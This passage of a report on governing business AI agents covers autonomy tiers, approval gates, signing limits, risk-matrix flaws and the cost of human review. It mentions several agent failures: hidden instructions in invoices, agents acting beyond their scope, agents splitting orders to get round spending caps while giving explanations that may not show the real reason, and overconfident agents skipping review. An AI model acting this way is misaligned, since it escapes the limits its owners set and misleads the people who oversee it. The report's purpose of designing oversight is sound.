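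The risk tier also determines what evidence the company needs before it deploys the agent and before it gives the agent more authority. This evidence can include tests in an isolated copy of the workplace, accuracy thresholds and comparisons with human performance. For teams of agents, the Forum adds a rule that when one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both agents' profiles allow. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to pay bills could ask another agent to pay them.

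Governing agents this way takes work. Every deployment needs named owners, approvals and a review schedule, though the Forum lets organisations vary the level of detail with the risk. It advises them to start with uses where errors are minor and reversible, and to write down the expected benefit so they can weigh it against the cost of governance. The Forum calls the profile an early contribution to a future standard, and each company still has to map the tiers onto its own risk categories.

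### One table for a security team

A single department can manage with a much simpler system. Zeltser, a security practitioner, wrote the *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) for teams that use AI agents to defend their networks. It puts the decisions in one table with a row for each workflow. Zeltser divides an agent's actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. Each row sets a separate level of autonomy for each class, from L0, where a person does everything, to L4, where the agent acts alone and a person audits it later. At L2, a person approves every action before it takes effect. Each row also lists an accountable person, the gate, the remaining risk and an expiry date.

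Zeltser tests reversibility more precisely than IMDA or Dayos. A change counts as a write only if the agent can put everything back in the same system with the authority it already has. If recovery depends on a backup, the action is a delete, because somebody may have misconfigured the backup or it may have expired by the time anyone needs it. An agent that turns off a firewall rule can turn it on again, so turning it off is a write, but removing the rule is a delete. Zeltser also points out that withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what someone did with it, which is the problem with Dayos's access requests.

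A team decides which actions need human approval by considering how much damage a wrong action could do and whether someone can undo it "faster than the damage spreads". In one of Zeltser's invented examples, an agent may turn off firewall rules that nobody has used for 90 days, but an engineer must approve each permanent removal. The team can let the agent delete rules within set limits after two quarters without an outage or a wrong deletion. If there is a single outage, the team starts requiring approval for turning rules off as well.

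That promotion could come too early. There may be too few removals in two quarters to show that mistakes are rare. An engineer also approved each one, so the record would partly reflect the engineer's skill. The accountable person would need to know how many bad removals the engineer had stopped.

The expiry date is a better safeguard. When a row expires without renewal, every class above L2 drops to L2, so neglect leads to more supervision. The drop includes reading, which could nearly halt a workflow. Zeltser intends that friction because it pushes the accountable person to review the agent's record promptly.

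The same columns would work for an agent that pays invoices. Invoices come from outsiders, who could hide instructions to the agent in them. For workflows with untrusted content, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for every class in which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse, with tighter limits on any class that must stay higher. The accounts-payable agent could read invoices without approval, but would need approval to change bank details, email suppliers or pay.

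Enforcing the table is harder than filling it in. According to Zeltser, few products that agents connect to can require approval for one class of action while letting another run freely. Where neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he advises lowering it to one the team can enforce.

### How many organisations use tiers?

Surveys suggest that many organisations limit what agents may do alone according to risk, but few have thorough governance. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that their agents act alone on low-risk tasks and that people review higher-risk actions. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders from 24 countries and found that only 21% of organisations had mature governance for agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging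 Ahead With AI Agents*. Mature governance includes clear boundaries between decisions an agent can make alone and those that need approval. The two findings are compatible because Deloitte's standard also includes live monitoring and audit trails, which a company can lack even if it requires approval for risky actions.

In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 45% of respondents said one obstacle was defining when agents may act alone and when they need approval.

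Some of the most alarming-sounding survey figures are hard to interpret. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. But a company that carefully matches AI independence to risk would give the same answer about its lowest-risk uses. It is more informative that 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

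In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisations allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Companies rarely change their policies that fast, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop.

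Practice also appears to depart from policy. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see what agents they had, yet 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they didn't know about and so couldn't have placed in any matrix. At least one incident involving an agent had occurred at 65% of them. The alliance's sponsor, Token Security, sells tools for finding and controlling agents, so it has an interest in high figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a separate survey, by the research firm EMA, found the same percentage of enterprises had seen agents go beyond their intended scope.

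The most recent survey, released by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) on 3 December, comes closest to comparing organisations with and without strong controls. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations and sign contracts at 19%. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

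Among organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 77% of those with these controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Only about 105 respondents, 6% of the sample, had these controls, and their organisations may be better run in other ways. The answers are also self-reported, and an organisation without detection may believe it stopped every error because it never noticed the others, which would make the real gap larger than 15 points. Of the organisations with these controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. Organisations seem to give agents more freedom when they can detect and repair their mistakes.

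## What can signing limits for employees teach about limits for agents?

Organisations had to decide how far to trust subordinates with their money long before AI agents existed. Many write the answer down in a delegation-of-authority schedule, which lists who may commit the organisation, to what, up to what amount and with whose countersignature. Employees who want to exceed their limit must take the decision to someone with a higher one. In the company with the accounts-payable agent, part of the schedule might look like this:

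| Commitment | Who may make it | Limit | Countersignature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice that matches an order, to an account the company has paid before | Agent | €10,000 | None |
| Pay any other invoice | Clerk | €50,000 | None |
| Pay a larger invoice | Finance director | €250,000 | Clerk, who confirms delivery |
| Sign a supply contract | Finance director | €250,000 | Head of the department that needs the goods |
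| Change a supplier's bank details | Clerk | No amount applies | A second clerk, who phones the supplier |

The agent can prepare the work in the other rows, but a person has to commit the company. Only one of the three conditions in the agent's row is an amount, so a €300 invoice with no matching order goes to the clerk. Such schedules often use amounts because anyone can check them, but the amount is a poor guide to whether the company can undo a commitment. For example, a change of bank details costs nothing but can misdirect every later payment.

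### Warrants and thresholds in US federal contracting

The US government's purchasing rules contain a large and unusually public set of signing limits. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. Each holds a written certificate of appointment, known as a warrant. The regulation's *1.603-3 Appointment* requires the warrant to state any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law, and *1.602-1 Authority* requires the limits to be readily available to the public. An officer with a $1 million warrant must still make sure that all required clearances and approvals are in place before signing a contract below that sum.

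Some agencies separate the power to set limits from the power to spend. At the Federal Highway Administration, certain managers can issue warrants for simplified purchases but can't sign contracts unless they are also appointed as contracting officers. A company could apply this to agents by having someone without access to the payment system set the agent's limit, and by giving the agent no way to change it.

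Agencies can authorise employees without a warrant, in writing, to buy things they will use themselves, up to the micro-purchase threshold. That threshold has been $15,000 since 1 October 2025, according to *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from GSA SmartPay, the government's payment-card programme. Exceptions include construction and some services, and agencies may set lower limits for their own cardholders. The Department of Energy explains that the threshold rose from $10,000 as part of an inflation adjustment. The same adjustment raised the simplified acquisition threshold, the limit for purchases that officers can make under lighter procedures, from $250,000 to $350,000. Without such adjustments, a fixed limit becomes stricter as prices rise.

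The government is now rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Virtually all agencies already use the new text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), although the parts on simplified purchasing were still proposals in September. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text for commercial products, people making micro-purchases need to verify a price only if they have reason to doubt it or don't understand the market, because checking every price may cost more than it saves. Other restrictions apply however small the purchase, including the FAR's prohibitions on certain drones.

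Thresholds give employees a reason to split purchases. An employee who wanted $40,000 of equipment without the extra procedures could place three orders of about $13,300 each. The regulation's *Part 13* forbids buyers to break up a larger requirement "merely to" stay under a threshold, and the new text keeps a ban on dividing requirements. Because of the word "merely", whether a split is allowed depends on the buyer's motive. Three orders for three separate needs are legitimate, and an auditor can ask the employee what the needs were.

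A rule against splitting orders to get around a signing limit is harder to apply to an AI agent than to an employee. The agent might split an order because the supplier's website limits the quantity, or because the payment system rejected the full amount and accepted smaller ones. Its explanation may not reveal the real reason. A cap on its total spending over a period is easier to enforce because it applies whatever the reason for the split.

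Federal buyers already have arrangements of this kind. With bulk funding, a finance officer reserves a lump sum for a particular purpose and period, and the contracting officer draws on it without seeking authority to spend each time. A blanket purchase agreement is like a charge account with a supplier. It must cap each purchase and list the people who may place orders. It can also cap the total, and the agency must review it at least once a year. A blanket purchase agreement is a better model for an AI agent than a warrant alone, because the supplier also knows who may order and how much they can spend.

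### Who pays when someone exceeds a limit?

If a federal employee makes a deal without authority, it generally doesn't bind the government. An official who has the authority can approve it afterwards under *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*. Among other conditions, the government must have benefited or be about to benefit, the price must be fair, and the money must have been available when the employee made the commitment. Under Education Department rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, the chief of a contracting office can ratify commitments of up to $25,000, and larger ones go to the head of the contracting activity.

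A supplier can lose out even when the misunderstanding was honest. In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers had planted 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land previously sown with winter wheat. A local committee acting for the government's crop insurer told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay because its regulations, published in the *Federal Register*, excluded reseeded land. The US Supreme Court sided with the insurer by five votes to four, ruling that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative is exceeding their authority. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the *Register*.

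The court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. The difference comes from agency law, in which an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of authority:

- Actual authority exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take the action.
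- Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the outsider's belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct.

Suppose a company employs a purchasing manager who may place orders of up to €20,000. The company has given him that title and paid for his orders for years without telling suppliers about the limit. If he orders an €80,000 machine, the company can discipline him for breaching his duty, but it may still have to honour the contract even though he had no actual authority to make it.

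Apparent authority depends on the company's own conduct. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* explains that an agent's acts alone can never create it. A stranger who phones a supplier and falsely claims to be the purchasing manager therefore doesn't bind the company. But apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the company dismisses the manager without telling his regular suppliers, they may reasonably go on accepting his orders.

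### Can an AI agent bind the company?

A computer program cannot be an agent in this legal sense, even when it acts as an intermediary, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law. But contract law largely prevents a company from disowning its software's agreements on that basis. Ohio's law on automated transactions, reproduced by Trellis, allows two parties' software to form a contract even if no person was aware of what it did or reviewed the terms.

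The United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national legislation. An automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. UNCITRAL leaves the legal consequences to other rules, so a company may still have a defence against an obviously mistaken order.

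Suppose a company instructs its agent in the prompt not to order anything above €10,000, and the agent accepts a quote for €80,000. The supplier never saw the prompt, so the company would be unwise to rely on that instruction to get out of the contract. This is another reason to enforce the limit in software, which can block the acceptance before it reaches the supplier.

The company can also tell suppliers that any order above €10,000 needs confirmation from a named person. A supplier that ignored that notice would struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on the agent. Businesses could put such procedures in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated contracting, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of May.

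### Spending limits that software enforces

In its collection of case studies, IMDA describes a preventive limit that Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has built into its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human-resources director issues a short-lived digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, the government-mandated contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. The director sets that maximum at the base salaries plus a margin.

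Every action then passes through a protected hardware environment, which checks it against the credential, blocks anything outside the agreed scope and logs the attempt. Salaries and bank account numbers stay inside that environment. The agent sees only reference codes and the reasons for any flags, so an attacker who manipulated it couldn't make it reveal the salaries or account numbers.

The ceiling catches only errors that push total pay above it. Suppose base salaries total €400,000 and the director adds a margin of 5%, for a ceiling of €420,000. If the agent turned a €4,000 salary into €40,000, the total would rise to €436,000 and the hardware would block the transfer. But a duplicate payment of €4,000 would fit within the margin, so another check would have to catch it. If somebody added a fictitious employee before the director calculated the ceiling, the ceiling would include that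 salary too. Terminal 3 doesn't report how large its margin is or how many payments the hardware has blocked.

Terminal 3's credential is a form of signed mandate, a digital statement of what an agent may do. The signature lets software check who issued the mandate and that nobody has altered it. If an agent also had to show its mandate to the seller, the seller's software could refuse an order above the limit. That would partly answer Jackson's objection, because sellers wouldn't need to look up the limit in a public register. When agents handle financial transactions, IMDA advises organisations to use standard commerce protocols where they apply, and it lists protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google.

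Proposals for banks are less developed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book by an IBM France engineer, outlines thresholds at which agents in regulated firms would pass decisions to people, based on the amount involved and the level of risk. The thresholds still need to be calibrated to each firm's appetite for risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Signing limits for employees rely partly on deterrence. The US health department's *Subpart 301.6—Career Development, Contracting Authority, and Responsibilities* makes employees who enter into unauthorised commitments subject to disciplinary action. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, and nobody can recover damages from it. A company can make a person accountable for the agent's limits, which may lead them to set the limits carefully. But that person doesn't make the individual decisions, so their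 accountability doesn't deter the agent from approving a doubtful invoice.

Employees also use judgment within their limits. A clerk with a €50,000 limit is supposed to question a strange €2,000 invoice, and a contracting officer must check that a purchase is lawful before signing. A company that gives an agent the clerk's limit without an equivalent check has copied only part of the control. The agent's row in the schedule therefore needs narrower conditions than the clerk's, such as a matching purchase order and a familiar account.

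Limits on single transactions also rely on people working slowly to keep the total down. A clerk who can pay up to €10,000 per invoice and handles 40 invoices a day can pay out at most €400,000 a day. An agent with the same limit that handles 40 invoices a minute could pay out €24 million in an hour. The cap on each payment still limits the damage from a single large mistake, but an agent also needs a cap on its total spending, as in bulk funding or Terminal 3's monthly ceiling.

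A warrant sets the signing limit for one officer, but a company can run many copies of an agent. If ten copies each have a daily allowance of €50,000, the company has authorised spending of up to €500,000 a day. It would be safer to attach the allowance to the bank account or to a mandate that all the copies share.

A countersignature is also weaker when both signers are copies of one model. A second signature helps because two people are less likely to make the same mistake and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. Copies are likely to share mistakes, as Ghanem warns, so for large payments the countersignature should come from a person or from a check that doesn't rely on that model.

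Some features of these schedules work better for software than for people. An employee can sign a contract above their limit and leave the employer to deal with it, whereas a payment system can block an agent's request if it exceeds the limit. Expiry dates are also easier to enforce, since a credential can stop working at the end of the month. If every copy of the agent has to present a valid credential for each payment, the company can stop them all by revoking it. The company would still have to tell suppliers, who might otherwise keep treating the agent's earlier orders as valid.

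## Are grids of severity and likelihood a sound basis for tiers?

Signing limits mostly cap the size of a loss without accounting for how likely it is. Many schemes for agents, including Singapore's, take both into account. The usual tool for combining them is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Its designer colours each cell in advance, usually green, yellow or red, and the colour determines how to treat the risks in that cell. For an agent, green might mean that it acts alone, yellow that a person must approve the action, and red that the agent may not take it.

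### How a grid misranks risks

Users of risk matrices commonly define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. The product is the expected loss, or the average loss per action over many repetitions. In the simplest grid, both scales run from 0 to 1 with a cut at 0.5, and the cells cover these expected losses:

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood above 0.5** | Middle: 0 to 0.5 | Top: 0.25 to 1 |
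| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Bottom: 0 to 0.25 | Middle: 0 to 0.5 |

An action with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.43, but it lands in a middle cell because its likelihood is just below the cutoff. An action that scores 0.55 on both scales lands in the top cell, although its expected loss is only 0.30. A company that followed the grid would put the tighter restriction on the less risky action.

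The grid separates the extremes, since everything in the top cell has a higher expected loss than anything in the bottom one. But the range of expected losses in the middle cells overlaps with both, and the difficult approval decisions concern actions in the middle. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

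A matrix can even do worse than chance if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse outcomes are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which the two add up to a constant. If the constant is 0.75, an action with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35, so it falls in the bottom cell with an expected loss of 0.14. An action with a severity of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.15 and falls in a middle cell, but its expected loss is only 0.09. The same reversal affects every pair with one action in the bottom cell and one in a middle cell, so someone who used the grid to pick the riskier of the two would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

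Vatanpour and colleagues also looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still rated the riskier infections higher. The researchers got a misranking only after adding artificial data points that fitted the overall pattern. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only 12 infections and the severity ratings were judgments.

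They also point out that risk management tends to create a negative correlation between severity and likelihood, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms. A company that puts its strictest checks on its agent's largest payments will make errors in those payments rarer. The more effective those checks are, the less the company can trust a grid to compare large payments with small ones.

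### Categories that are too wide

A risk matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, discuss a drilling matrix whose highest severity category starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss would fall in the same category as a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

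The likelihood scale can be even less informative for agents. If a grid has three equal rows, the bottom one covers every likelihood up to 33%. Few companies would keep an agent that got a third of its payments wrong, so nearly all actions by the agents they do keep would fall in that row, whether those agents fail once in ten attempts or once in 100,000.

Changing the colours doesn't solve this. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's proof that a three-by-three grid with three colours can meet three basic consistency requirements in only one way. One is that every risk in a red cell must exceed every risk in a green cell. To meet all three, the whole bottom row and left column must be green, the top right corner red and the rest yellow. This puts unlikely catastrophes in the green tier, where an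 agent could act alone. The result follows from the arithmetic, because the bottom row includes likelihoods close to zero, but it contradicts proposals such as Bahidika's, which forbid catastrophic actions.

The contradiction arises partly because expected loss is an incomplete measure of risk. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that risk also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. If a single loss of €5 million would bankrupt a company, the company should fear that loss more than a thousand separate losses of €5,000.

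On a logarithmic scale, each category covers values ten times larger than the last, so error rates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 fall in different rows. But if both axes use such categories, the expected losses within one cell can still differ by a factor of 100. Vatanpour and colleagues sorted the Canadian blood data on logarithmic scales, and risks in the green category differed by a factor of 1,000.

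### Multiplying labels

Many organisations number the severity and likelihood categories and multiply the two numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that these scores are ordinal, meaning they rank the categories but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two scores has no defined meaning.

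Suppose a company rates likelihood and severity as 1, 2 or 3 and multiplies the two ratings. An unlikely but severe error scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a moderately likely, moderately severe one scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the company renumbers the severity levels 1, 2 and 10, their order stays the same, but the first error now scores 10 and the second still scores 4.

Thomas and colleagues found the same problem in the drilling example. When higher numbers meant greater risk, heavy losses of drilling fluid scored 20, a well-control problem 15 and a blowout 12. When they reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant the greatest risk, the blowout moved from last place to first. The first set of scores had ranked the three in reverse order of expected loss, which their midpoint estimates put at about $1.2 million for the fluid, $1.25 million for well control and $2.5 million for the blowout.

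### The score in *Recursive Governance*

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score that financial institutions could use to sort their agents into three tiers, which determine how thoroughly each agent is tested. It has three inputs:

- Impact (*I*) runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations inform a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10.
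- Autonomy (*A*) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
- Tool access (*T*) adds 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones, up to a total of 20.

The score is *R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*, with a maximum of 38. Agents scoring below 15.2 go into the lowest-risk tier, and those scoring 28.5 or above go into the highest.

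The formula multiplies two ordinal scores and can rank agents badly as a result. Compare an agent that sends wire transfers unless someone stops it before a timeout with one that gives advice and has no supervision:

| | Sends wire transfers | Gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 10 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 5 |
| Tool access | 5 (one irreversible tool) | 1 (one external, read-only tool) |
| Score | 14.0 | 15.4 |
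| Risk tier | Lowest | Middle |

The agent that can move money gets the lower tier. Agents in the highest tier must pass tests against instructions that attackers hide in the material they read, but the lowest tier requires only checks on the distribution of outputs. Reversibility hardly affects the result, since replacing a reversible tool with an irreversible one adds only one point out of 38.

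Adding tools can by itself raise an agent's tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that it never can. They prove only that tool access, which adds at most 8 points, can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier if its other scores are negligible. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 without tools, and 14 tools that only read internal data would raise it to 15.4 and into the middle tier. In the paper's inventory of 17 agents, seven would drop a tier without their tool points.

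The formula's weights are also arbitrary. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't derive the 0.6 from data on losses. Their simulation tests how failures spread between agents and whether monitoring detects changes in the agents' reasoning, but not whether agents with higher scores cause more harm. Wall found a similar problem in a US Army matrix that weighted severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4 with no stated reason.

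### Why agents make likelihood harder to rate

A likelihood rating assumes that the error rate is fairly stable. An agent's error rate changes with its tasks, instructions and tools, and the supplier of the underlying model can replace it at any time. Narayanan and Nagaraj sensibly propose suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. This prevents an institution from relying on an outdated rating, but every new model version would interrupt the agent's work.

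Attackers are a separate problem because they choose the cases in which the agent is most likely to fail. The accounts-payable agent might correctly handle 999 of 1,000 ordinary requests to change bank details, which looks like a low likelihood of error. But a fraudster who discovers what the agent gets wrong can send that kind of request every time and target the company's largest supplier, so the average error rate is a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do.

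Like IMDA's method, other schemes are circular because their risk ratings already depend on the agent's autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores each of its dimensions from 1 to 3, and an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1. For autonomy, a score of 1 means a person approves every action, so removing approval would itself raise the rating. *Recursive Governance* counts autonomy twice, because its highest impact score already assumes that nobody confirms the agent's actions.

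A company can avoid the circularity by first rating each action as if nobody would check it, then using that rating to decide whether the action needs a gate. It can then estimate the remaining risk with the gate in place.

### Why people still use grids

A group can fill in a grid in an afternoon. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, finds grids very effective for getting timely results in workshops and for presenting data. He accepts Cox's call for caution but criticises Cox's article for its poor table of consequence definitions. His criticism suggests that better-designed matrices might do better. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the grid as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first.

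Vatanpour and colleagues likewise oppose abandoning matrices. They think building one can start a valuable discussion about what might go wrong, provided the matrix informs the decision and doesn't replace it. Even Thomas and colleagues, who want the oil industry to stop using matrices, concede that using one may be better than doing nothing.

But participants may agree on a rating and mean different things by it. Thomas and colleagues found that "frequent" meant more than once a year in one oil-industry paper and more than once in ten years in another. They also cite research in which people interpreted "very likely" as anything from 43% to 99%, although the guidelines defined it as above 90%. The information-services company Wolters Kluwer argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and making sure the critical controls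 work. For an agent, that would mean asking how a fraudulent payment could get through and which check would stop it.

### Do the alternatives work better?

The most direct replacement for a grid is a range of real quantities. Krisper recommends estimating ranges for likelihood and loss, simulating many combinations and comparing the resulting losses with what the organisation can tolerate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays 500 invoices a month without approval. The finance director thinks that between 0.1% and 1% of payments are wrong and that an error costs between €100 and €2,000 on average. The expected monthly loss is then between €50 and €10,000. That range is wide, but a yellow cell would have hidden the uncertainty, and the company can narrow the range by auditing past payments. Because the loss is in euros, the company can also compare it with the cost of review.

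Tests can supply some of these numbers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a measure that multiplies the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of its violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of test runs, with an average severity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its risk is 0.006. Someone still has to assign the severities, and the tests have to resemble the agent's real work.

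The evidence that numbers lead to better decisions is limited. O'Reilly's *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, a chapter from a book on cybersecurity, reports that quantitative methods measurably improve risk assessments, but its authors are recommending their own approach. Quantitative assessments can also be misleading. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. According to JPT's *Quantitative risk assessments*, the refinery's assessment relied too heavily on historical data that didn't reflect conditions there, and it underestimated the likelihood of human and organisational error. A company that estimated its agent's error rate from an earlier model's record could make a similar mistake.

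A better design can also improve the grid itself. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge designed a matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases, and the UK government used this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used the Winton Centre's matrix answered 11 of 18 risk-comparison questions correctly, but seven wrong answers is still a lot for a tool that companies might use to decide which actions need approval. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes basing the grid on probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard will be, so that forecasters can check afterwards how good their warnings were. A company could do the same by recording how often it expects each type of agent action to fail and comparing that with its logs.

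Rules based on the worst credible outcome don't require an estimate of likelihood, which is useful when an attacker may choose the case. ARC has a related rule, under which a single score of 3 puts the whole agent in the high-risk tier. This keeps an average from hiding a dangerous property, but it also makes the top tier very broad. An agent with long-term memory gets a 3 for persistence, so a harmless note-taking assistant could be in the same tier as an agent that trades shares. Applying the rule to individual actions would reduce this problem, although people would still disagree about which outcomes are credible. ARC's illustrative example can't show whether ARC prevents more harm than a grid would.

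For the accounts-payable agent, the two main alternatives suit different actions. Small, frequent payments produce enough data to estimate a range of losses, and no single error is ruinous. Changes to a major supplier's bank details are too rare to give a reliable error rate, and they attract fraudsters. If the company pays that supplier €40,000 a month and would take two months to notice a fraud, the worst credible loss is about €80,000, which is enough to justify requiring a phone call to the supplier.

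## When is human review worth its cost?

A clerk can phone a supplier to check an invoice in a few minutes. The call is worth making to prevent an €80,000 fraud, but a company that phoned about every €20 invoice would spend more on the calls than the errors could cost it. Review becomes worth its cost somewhere between those amounts. A company can work out where from four numbers: how often the agent is right, what an error costs, what a review costs and how often the reviewer misses an error.

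### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that an action the agent proposes is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of having a person review it. An agent that acts alone causes an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L* per action. If the reviewer catches every error, a reviewed action costs only *c*. Review is therefore cheaper when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives a threshold for escalation:

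*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises expected cost, as long as the agent's estimate of *p* is correct. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. If an error costs 1,000 times as much, it should escalate below 99.9%.

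Reviewers also miss things. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds a term for this in a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements. Let *r* be the probability that an action is still wrong after review. A reviewed action then costs *c* + *rL* on average, and review is cheaper when *c* + *rL* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives

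*p* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose an accounts-payable agent is right 99% of the time, a review costs $5, and 0.2% of payments are still wrong after review (*r* = 0.002).

| | An error costs $400 | An error costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost if the agent acts alone | 0.01 × $400 = $4 | 0.01 × $4,000 = $40 |
| Average cost with review | $5 + 0.002 × $400 = $5.80 | $5 + 0.002 × $4,000 = $13 |
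| Escalate if *p* is below | 98.55% | 99.675% |
| Cheaper choice | Act alone | Review |

Review prevents eight errors in every 1,000 payments, so it breaks even when an error costs $5 / 0.008 = $625.

The value of *r* is unlikely to stay fixed as an agent improves. A reviewer who approves a correct payment leaves it correct, so *r* is mostly the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If *r* did stay fixed, then under the formula an agent that errs less often than *r* would never escalate, even if an error would be catastrophic, because the threshold approaches 1 − *r* as *L* grows. If the error rate of the agent in the example fell to 0.1% and the reviewer still caught 80% of its errors, *r* would fall to 0.0002, and review would pay once an error cost more than $6,250.

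Reviewers can also introduce errors, so Lonkar wants organisations to count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. With the better agent, review prevents 0.8 errors per 1,000 payments. A clerk who wrongly changed one correct payment in 1,000 would do more harm than good if those mistakes cost as much as the agent's.

### Overconfident agents

An agent that applies the threshold itself has to estimate *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if its estimates are too high by a constant μ, it escalates only when *p* is below the threshold minus μ. Their second theorem is that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, since an overconfident agent acts alone too often and an underconfident one escalates unnecessarily.

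When errors are expensive, even slight overconfidence can lead an agent to skip a worthwhile review. For the $4,000 errors above, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 99.675%. If it is right 99% of the time but its confidence is 99.8%, it makes the payment without escalating, at an average cost of $40 instead of $13. Overconfidence of less than one percentage point therefore costs the company $27 per payment. Underconfidence costs less in this example, where needlessly escalating the $400 cases would waste $1.80 each time.

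Most of the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments overestimated their accuracy. Instead of relying on the agent's estimate, a company can audit past payments of each type and use the measured accuracy as *p*. Each type of payment then has a single rule, which amounts to a fixed gate, so the company can no longer approve the easy cases within a type without review.

### Deciding at each step of a task

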